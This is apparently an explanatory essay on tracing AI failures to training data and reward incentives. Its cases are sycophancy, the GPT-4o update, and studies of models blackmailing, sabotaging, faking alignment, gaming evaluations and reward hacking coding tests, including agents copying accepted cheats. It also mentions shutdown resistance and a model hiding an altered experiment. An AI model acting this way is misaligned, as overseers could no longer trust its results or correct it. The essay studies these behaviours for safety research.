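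The evidence that models recognize tests is the broadest, although a probe that separates benchmark questions from chat may partly be detecting their format. The evidence that this recognition influences behavior is strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering and natural variation give consistent results. None of these models yet has a complete explanation that links recognition, through an identified computation, to a measured difference in real use. To get one, researchers would need to compare matched tasks from tests and everyday use in a single model, find the activations that naturally differ between them, and show that undoing this difference removes the gap in behavior.

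## Tracing the failure to training data

Training Llama as an assistant strengthened the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. The training data may explain why.

On a data account of a failure, the model would have lacked the disposition to fail that way, or had a weaker one, if certain training examples had been absent or different. This explanation is etiological, but training data are a different kind of cause from the user's prompt. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they make mouse movements have that effect. When a chatbot abandons a correct answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", the question is the triggering cause, and the training data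 are among the structuring causes. Changing the data may remove the disposition, which would remain if users merely avoided the question.

### Finding the right stage of training

Researchers can narrow the search for the responsible data by comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. For sycophancy, such comparisons seem to disagree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 12% of the time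 before preference training and 32% of the time after it.

Both studies included OLMo 3 7B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement, but the tests differed. Blank and colleagues challenged the model's answers to multiple-choice questions with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, and their rebuttals grew stronger until they included justifications and citations. OLMo 3 gave way to these rebuttals in 60.5% of cases before preference training and in 63.8% after it. Preference training may have made the model more responsive to bare insistence without making it much more responsive to arguments.

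Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, likewise found that two forms of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model deferred to a wrong claim placed in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The base models they could test largely did not give up a stated answer when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but all the fine-tuned models did. The stage that contributed most to this second form depended on the training recipe. OLMo 2 gave up its answers more often after each stage of fine-tuning, while Tülu 3 did so most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training. The other two studies also found a drop in Tülu 3 after preference training.

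Counting changed answers can hide what training did. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one, in log-probability, and how much of that lead the suggestion took away:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if its effect is at least as large as the original answer's lead. If a base model's answer leads by 1 and a suggestion reduces that lead by 1.5, the answer changes. If a fine-tuned model's answer leads by 4 and the same suggestion reduces the lead by 3, the answer stays the same, although the suggestion had twice the effect. Fine-tuning increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, so a model can look less sycophantic after training even if the training made it no less responsive to the user's claims.

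### From similar examples to influential ones

The simplest way to look for the responsible data is to search for examples that resemble the failure, but this works only if the data contain such examples. Blank and colleagues searched OLMo 3's preference data, about 260,000 pairs of replies, for conversations in which a user pushes back and the model wrongly agrees. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. In 11 of them the user made a factual correction, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Training on this dataset still more than doubled the behaviour, so a similarity search would have missed the dataset's effect.

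Influence functions estimate an example's effect instead of its resemblance to the failure. Suppose the trained weights minimise the average loss, or prediction error, over n training examples. Give one example, z, a little extra weight ε and minimise again. The optimal weights, θ, shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how changing each weight would change the error on that example. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves steeply, a single example moves the weights less. If φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of giving way, then

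influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has one weight, and ∇φ is 3, H is 2 and ∇L(z) is −0.4. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so with 1,000 training examples the formula predicts that φ will fall by 0.0006.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the change in weighting is tiny. None of these assumptions holds exactly when researchers remove a fifth of a language model's training data. The Hessian is also far too large to compute in full, so they approximate it. An influence score is therefore a fallible prediction of what retraining would do.

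The scores can also reflect wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind a piece of violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they instead measured influence on an internal direction for "evil", they found data about conspiracy theories and criminality.

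Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked influence scores by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 45% of the time. They then retrained it with different fifths of the data removed, using 12 random seeds for each condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

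Fine-tuning on only the least influential 5% of examples still produced harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original model. Whether these examples count as a cause of misalignment depends on the alternative, because they make the model worse than no fine-tuning would, but apparently better than fine-tuning on only the other bad advice would.

### Projecting data onto a direction

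Computing influence for millions of examples is expensive. A method from 2025 called persona vectors uses an internal direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, to score data more cheaply. Kowal and colleagues describe the score as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the direction, x is a prompt, y is the reply in the training data and y′ is the reply the model would already give. The function a gives the model's activations on a prompt and reply. A high score means that the training reply is more sycophantic, by this measure, than the model's own. If the model already flatters the user just as much, the example has little to add. An even cheaper version leaves out y′ and scores only the training reply.

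Using Qwen2.5-7B, Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples in four fine-tuning datasets by each method, removed the high-scoring or low-scoring ones, and retrained the model. For sycophancy, projection with y′ worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and was the best method they tested on two. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with y′, 57 seconds without it, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

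The projection is fast because it simplifies the influence function it is derived from. Kowal and colleagues ignore the curvature of the loss and assume, in effect, that a shift in activations on a training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt. This assumption leaves out how the model generalises, which is reasonable when the training data resemble the situation where the failure occurs. But when the flawed data were wrong solutions to maths problems and the trait was malice, the version that needed the least computation sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

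Yang and colleagues compared stages of training by projecting their data onto a sycophancy direction. Preference data and supervised fine-tuning data had similar average projections, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from the supervised stage. They infer that supervised fine-tuning probably exposes models to the most sycophancy, though they stress that projections do not establish causes.

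There are three reasons to be cautious about this inference. First, the high-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the low-scoring ones were drier, so the direction may partly measure warmth. Second, adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, well within the margin of error. The increase in SmolLM3 was 26.5 points. Third, multiplying an average score by the number of examples assumes that an example has the same effect in either stage, but preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, rewards the difference between a chosen and a rejected reply. Swapping which reply is chosen in every pair would reverse what the training rewards but leave the texts, and their average projection, unchanged.

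### Changing the data and training again

The direct way to test whether training data caused a failure is to remove or alter the suspect examples, retrain from the same starting point, and see whether the behaviour changes. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports such a test on a failure that nobody had planted. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. It refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of samples when the request added "(no more than 50 words)". Before preference training, it refused both versions.

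The researchers, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, took 150 prompts that showed this change and averaged the difference in activations between the later model's harmful reply and the earlier model's refusal. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they computed the corresponding difference between the accepted and rejected replies, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference aligned with the average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

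They then altered the data in three ways and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the accepted and rejected replies | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with replies from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

With 30,000 pairs removed, this ranking did better than a gradient-based method related to influence functions and a ranking by a language model prompted to judge toxicity. With the smallest number of pairs removed, both of those methods did better than this ranking. The researchers also removed pairs at random as a control. Once built, the ranking cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with about $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

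Removing the suspect pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their replies reduced it by 78%, but swapping also adds training in the opposite direction, so the larger fall does not mean that the pairs were responsible for 78% of the behaviour. Removing four source models also removes everything else those models contributed, and each ranking method selected a different four. The 63% fall is the clearest evidence that the suspect pairs contributed, and it leaves more than a third of the behaviour unexplained.

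### When no small set of examples is responsible

The same ranking method worked poorly on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used it to remove up to 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's preference data, with little effect on how often the model gave in to users. They suspected that the cause was spread thinly across the dataset, so they looked at how the pairs were created.

In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 12% for OLMo 3 before preference training. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's replies became the chosen ones, produced a rate of 0.6%. The replies were the same in both cases, and none of them had to be sycophantic to produce this difference.

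The researchers also trained 15 models with replies from different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone produced less than half the increase, which suggests the contrast between the replies matters more than what the chosen ones contain.

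This is strong evidence that the choice of source models made the difference, but weaker evidence that their sycophancy did. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so reversing the labels also reversed a preference for better writing. Pairing source models of equal quality but unequal sycophancy could separate the effect of sycophancy from that of writing quality.

If no single example was decisive, the question of which examples made OLMo 3 sycophantic may have no useful answer. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept in a network's hidden layers. A data account can still succeed in such cases by identifying a property of the whole dataset and showing what happens when that property changes.

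An example's effect can also depend on the other examples used with it. The bad career advice raised misalignment when researchers used it alone but lowered it as part of a larger set. Paulo and colleagues note that influence scores cannot reveal such interactions or explain why an example matters. They tried to predict the scores from how wrong, overconfident or subtle each piece of advice was, and found only moderate correlations.

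### The same behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in simulations. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have resulted from poor generalisation of other training, such as capabilities training. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that a model given tools and an ethical dilemma would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories.

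Researchers tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over simulations of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
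| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In both 30-million-token datasets, the model in the examples always resisted the temptation, and the replies differed mainly in whether they explained why. The quality of the explanation mattered in the advice data too. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

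A low score on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the advice data gave the best overall result. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI systems also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

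Training of this kind can make a model look safer in tests than it is in use, even if the model never recognises a test. This gap could look like evaluation gaming, so an investigator would need to check whether the training data covered the tests better than ordinary use before attributing the gap to evaluation awareness.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. The success of the new data supports this, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. They also cite improved alignment during later reinforcement learning as evidence against the other two explanations. But the runs they describe used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether training in other skills contributed.

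The experiments show that a complete account of the data has to explain how the model generalised from the training examples to situations they did not cover, as well as list the examples. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice data taught ethical reasoning rather than just correct answers, but they do not fully explain the mechanism. Replies with better reasons might also work by strengthening a general picture of Claude's character, or simply by being more varied. Each possibility would lead to different results in new situations, and researchers could test them by changing the reasons, the character and the variety separately.

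### Chance, closed data and the cost of retraining

Training involves chance, because researchers initialise some weights randomly and shuffle the data. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so even repeating the procedure exactly would trace the failure to somewhat different examples. A single retrained model can also differ from the original by chance. They repeated each condition 12 times, which is feasible when training takes a few thousand short examples and updates a small set of added weights, but nobody could afford to repeat the pretraining of a frontier model that often.

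Researchers often study small fine-tuning runs on deliberately narrow datasets, but these may make tracing a failure to its training data look easier than it is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that these changes reveal what the training data were about. Mixing in ordinary data mostly removed the traces. A method that succeeds on a narrow dataset may therefore fail on the broad mixtures that developers use for chatbots.

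Outsiders cannot run these tests on most commercial models, because the developers do not publish the data or the intermediate checkpoints. Even open models have gaps in their training history. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the supervised fine-tuning data for the models they studied. Those frontier models had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears in an open model before its own preference training could come from another company's preference training, whose data outsiders cannot inspect.

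A developer could save money by using a small model to find the responsible data, then removing that data before training a large one. The results on bad advice suggest that this would help only partly. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. On two of the three datasets, some pairs of models ranked the examples in partly opposite orders.

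## Tracing the failure to incentives in training

An incentive explanation is that a model behaves a certain way because that behaviour scored well in training. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on pairs of replies, and the same pairs made it more or less sycophantic depending on which reply in each pair they rewarded.

Tracing the failure to training incentives does not identify which parts of the model cause the behaviour. Training as an assistant strengthened Llama's opinion heads, but if those heads had been unavailable, the same rewards might have strengthened some other mechanism that produces agreement.

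### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists often explain one behaviour in two ways. A warbler flies south on a certain night in August because the days are getting shorter and a cold front has arrived. Warblers respond to short days this way because birds that stayed behind would have starved when their insect food disappeared in winter. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr called the first sort of cause proximate and the second ultimate. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) recount in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology arose because one side was looking for proximate causes and the other for ultimate ones.

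The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the explanation of any behaviour further, into four questions. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues adapt these questions to machines. The last column applies their scheme to the chatbot that abandons a correct answer.

| Question | What it asks about a machine | The chatbot that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers and generates the behaviour? | The user's doubt, and the heads that respond to it |
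| Development | How did this machine acquire it? | Training that rewarded agreement |
| Function | Which consequences make it persist? | Users like agreeable versions, so the developer keeps them |
| Evolution | Which past choices and market forces spread it? | Developers reuse data and methods from earlier models |

The training reward counts as part of development here because it changes a single model over time, whereas natural selection changes a population. A company's choice of which version of a model to release is closer to natural selection. Training and release decisions can favour the same behaviour.

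Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes works well for migration because flying south does not alter the seasons. Laland and colleagues point out that it works less well when a trait changes the selection acting on it. For example, peahens' preferences shape the peacock's tail, and the tail in turn shapes their preferences. Reinforcement learning is closer to the peacock case, because the reward model scores only replies that the model writes. The model's existing behavior therefore limits what the reward can strengthen.

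### How reward changes the odds

Developers usually want a model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. A standard way to express this is to choose the new model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the replies the new model writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The penalty β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The best possible model is

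π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects agreement with users' false beliefs. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty used here.) Suppose that every reply either agrees with the user or corrects them, and that agreeing replies all score Δr higher than correcting ones. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z, which leaves

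new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(Δr/β)

For example, a starting model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.25. If Δr is 0.5 and β is 0.25, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. This raises them to 1.85, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. Halving the penalty β would raise this to 93%.

The starting model matters as much as the reward. With the same Δr and β, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing only 7%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that a model confident enough in its own knowledge will show almost no amplification.

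In practice, agreeing replies do not all earn the same reward. The multiplier is then the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies, divided by the same average over correcting replies. These averages give great weight to rare, high scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine agreeing replies in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Agreement scores lower on average, and with a β of 2 its odds fall by about 9%. With a β of 0.25 its odds rise about fortyfold, because training concentrates on the rare agreeing replies that score 2. A developer who compared only average scores would wrongly predict a fall in this second case.

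### Explaining an end point

The formula describes where training leads but not how it gets there. Explanations of this kind are called equilibrium explanations, a term from Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). A well-known example is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage disappears. The reverse happens if females are scarce. Populations with very different histories should therefore end up with about the same ratio.

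Philosophers disagree about why such an account explains anything. *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice, 2013) argues that leaving out the actual history is part of the account's value, because it shows that the history was not needed for the result. Michael Strevens, whom Rice criticises, holds that the account still conveys some causal information and remains shallow until someone fills in the mechanisms. For a chatbot, the choice between these views depends on what the explanation is for. A developer can use the formula to predict roughly what a larger penalty would do, but not to decide which heads to remove.

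The parallel with the sex ratio is incomplete because the formula still contains π₀. Two models that start out differently will therefore finish differently under the same reward.

The formula also makes the strong assumptions that training finds the best possible policy, that the network can represent this policy, and that the reward model stays fixed. It treats each prompt separately, although a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

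Biologists' optimality models contain similar idealisations, such as infinite populations, but can still make testable predictions. Rice describes G. A. Parker's model of how long male dung flies should mate to fertilise eggs at the highest rate. The model predicted 41 minutes, and real flies averaged about 36. A comparable test for sycophancy would measure a language model's starting rate of agreement, the rewards and the penalty, use them to predict the rate of agreement after training, and compare that prediction with the observed rate.

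### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward contains one. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found in human preference data that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

A reward model can turn a mild preference into a large change in behaviour. Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which

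P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

If raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, the fitted reward gap is about 0.5. The earlier illustration used this same gap, which raised the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%.

However, agreement can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. Under this formula, the average reward gap is the average log-odds across pairs of replies, so one overwhelming defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average reward gap slightly favours correction.

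Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception and so think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. If so, having other people rate the replies should make the resulting model less sycophantic.

To measure the gap in practice, they took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with "Are you sure?" challenges than with suggested answers.

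The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of their nine comparisons. A training method's overall effect can depend on which prompts it uses and how large the gaps are.

The researchers next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change in sycophancy. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

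The best-of-N result is partly expected, because choosing replies by a score that favours agreement tends to produce agreement. The researchers had estimated the gap from replies that another model wrote under instructions to agree or correct. The result is informative mainly because that estimate still predicted the outcome for replies written without such instructions. But best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't show that a model learned to agree because of the reward.

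Changing the reward and training again would be a better test. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest change to the reward that should prevent amplification, which is a penalty on agreeing replies when the user is wrong. If all agreeing replies score the same and all replies that correct the user score the same, the penalty equals Δr. In the illustration, subtracting 0.5 would return the rate of agreement to 20%. If the increase in agreement disappeared after training with the changed reward, that would be good evidence that the reward gap had caused it. Shapira and colleagues have not run this experiment, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against a poor one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

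*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that sycophancy is built into any training that asks people which reply is better. More data would indeed not remove a bias that raters really have. But the argument is theoretical, and the reward models tested here favoured correction on most prompts, so comparisons between replies do not always reward agreement.

### The GPT-4o update

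OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o show how such incentives can work in a product. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which come from the same people who wrote the prompts. If the conjecture about raters is right, this feedback should be especially prone to rewarding agreement.

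In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose agreement originally scored 0.5 less than correction, and each of three changes improved its relative score by 0.2. Any one change would leave agreement 0.3 behind, so training would still discourage it, but all three together would put it 0.1 ahead, so training would encourage it.

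The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and by users' preferences between replies. If these measures favour agreement, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the trial. The same bias may therefore have affected both which replies training strengthened and which model OpenAI chose to release.

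OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

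The episode supports an incentive explanation, but not conclusively. Restoring the old model removed every part of the update, so the improvement does not show which part caused the problem. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, the company would have to repeat the training without it and keep everything else the same.

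### What could reward evaluation gaming?

For sycophancy, researchers can compare the scores of agreeing and correcting replies. A similar comparison is harder to define for evaluation gaming, because training gives no reward for anything a model does in real use. If a model behaved well only when it thought it was being graded, and it recognised every graded task, it would earn the same reward in training as a model that always behaved well, so the reward alone would give no reason to expect one model over the other.

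If different graded tasks reward different behaviour, training could favour a model that recognises which kind of task it has been given. For example, half of the tasks might be coding exercises with a faulty checker, where cheating earns 1 point and honesty earns 0, and half might be safety scenarios, where the points are reversed. A model that always cheats would average 0.5, and so would one that is always honest. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart, and cheats only on the coding exercises, would earn 1 every time. It would have learned to be honest when a task looks like a safety test. Whether it would also cheat in real use depends on which kind of task real use resembles.

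Olmo 3 32B mentioned tests more often after its last stage of training, but neither Heidari and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues showed that mentioning or recognising a test earned a higher reward. The mentions could have become more common only because the model learned to reason at greater length.

Hua guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising tests because Anthropic had stopped training on test-like scenarios. This concerns the incentive more directly, but Opus 4.5 also differed from earlier models in other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, add recognisable safety tests to the training of only one, and compare how much their behaviour depends on recognising a test.

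### The same reward can teach different things

The main objection to incentive explanations is that a reward strengthens behaviour without determining what the model comes to aim at. A chatbot rewarded for agreeing might learn to seek the user's approval, to treat whatever the user says as evidence, or merely to continue a conversation in an agreeable tone. All three would produce the same replies and earn the same score in training, but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

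The formula for the optimal policy does not distinguish between them. It gives the best distribution of replies for each prompt separately, so it does not determine the replies to prompts that were not part of training. A network generalises to those prompts through its shared weights, and how it generalises depends on what it had learned before.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that the user would not see the reply, and their results give some evidence against approval-seeking. People who reward replies they like can still reinforce a habit of agreement without giving the model any lasting interest in being liked.

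Anthropic tested how far a reward determines a model's wider behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a signal that makes the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments they knew were exploitable, which Anthropic had used in its real training.

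The model learned to cheat, as an incentive explanation would predict. In situations unrelated to the coding tasks, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and try to sabotage research code. The coding environments had not rewarded any of this.

The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The scoring and the rewarded behaviour were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference.

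Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other misconduct. Rewarding forbidden cheating would then strengthen a general tendency to misbehave, while permitting the cheating would break the association. Alternatively, the model may have learned to misbehave only when its instructions allow cheating, and tests without such instructions missed this. Researchers could check by adding the same permission to the tests for other misconduct. If the misbehaviour returned, permission during training would have limited when the model misbehaves rather than prevented it from learning to misbehave.

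In either case, the reward explains why the model cheats on coding tasks but only part of why it sabotages research. A fuller account would also have to cover the instructions used in training and the associations the model already had.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The incentives discussed so far act on one model during training. Companies also run many copies of a model as agents that can see one another's work, and the cause of a failure may then lie partly outside the model that fails. Rahwan and colleagues treat the behaviour of groups of machines as a separate subject for this reason.

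In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or break the rule against writing code just to pass the test. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% broke the rule.

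The influence of teammates does not explain this increase, because the file was still empty in the first round. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence defined success for them, so an incentive in the prompt had changed their behaviour without further training.

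In other experiments, teammates did influence whether agents cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead did little to reduce cheating, which suggests that the agents were not responding only to the prospect of success. The example may also have shown them how to cheat, or made cheating seem normal. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

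Training still matters given these results, because an accepted cheat can influence an agent only if the agent is disposed to copy it, and that disposition presumably comes from training. In Dretske's terms, the teammate's example is a triggering cause and the training is a structuring cause. A developer could reduce the spread of cheating by changing either one, such as by hiding teammates' submissions or training agents to report faulty tests even when others exploit them.

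Outside experiments, it is harder to tell how much of the cheating spreads from one agent to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more inclined to cheat than other agents. In Vaid's teams, every agent could open the shared file, whether or not it was looking for a way to cheat.

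## Deciding whether two explanations compete or combine

An agent in Vaid's experiments may have cheated both because it saw a teammate's cheat accepted and because training had disposed it to copy what it saw. Such explanations can both be true, so researchers who try to choose between them waste effort. But if a model disabled a shutdown mechanism only because its instructions confused it, it did not do so to survive. Researchers who treat such explanations as compatible may accept one that is wrong.

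### A test for competition

Two explanations compete only if they meet two conditions. First, they must answer the same question about the same phenomenon, with the same conditions and the same contrast. Second, they must predict different results for some possible intervention. If A and B are the explanations and Y is the behaviour, there must be some change x for which

P_A(Y | do(x)) ≠ P_B(Y | do(x)).

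Two explanations that don't compete by this test may describe earlier and later stages of one causal chain, or a whole and its parts. They may also answer different questions about why a model did one thing rather than another. For example, an ethical objection can explain why Gemini altered an experiment rather than going along with it, while something else can explain why it hid the change rather than disclosing it.

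An explanation can leave out a cause without ruling it out. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention attention heads, but finding that patching them has an effect wouldn't contradict it. Compatible explanations often compete only when someone adds the word "just", as in "it's just the training data".

The intervention has to be possible, but nobody needs to have carried it out. For example, only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal. Two explanations that predict different results from that retraining still compete, even though outsiders can't decide between them until OpenAI does it.

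### Does one sufficient cause leave work for another?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that explanations at different levels compete. Suppose someone reaches for a glass because she is thirsty. If events in her neurons are enough to move her arm, and her thirst is distinct from those events, then the thirst seems to play no part in causing the movement. The movement could have two sufficient causes, as a death can when two bullets hit a victim at once, but it is hard to believe that every action does. Kim concluded that mental properties either reduce to physical ones or have no effects.

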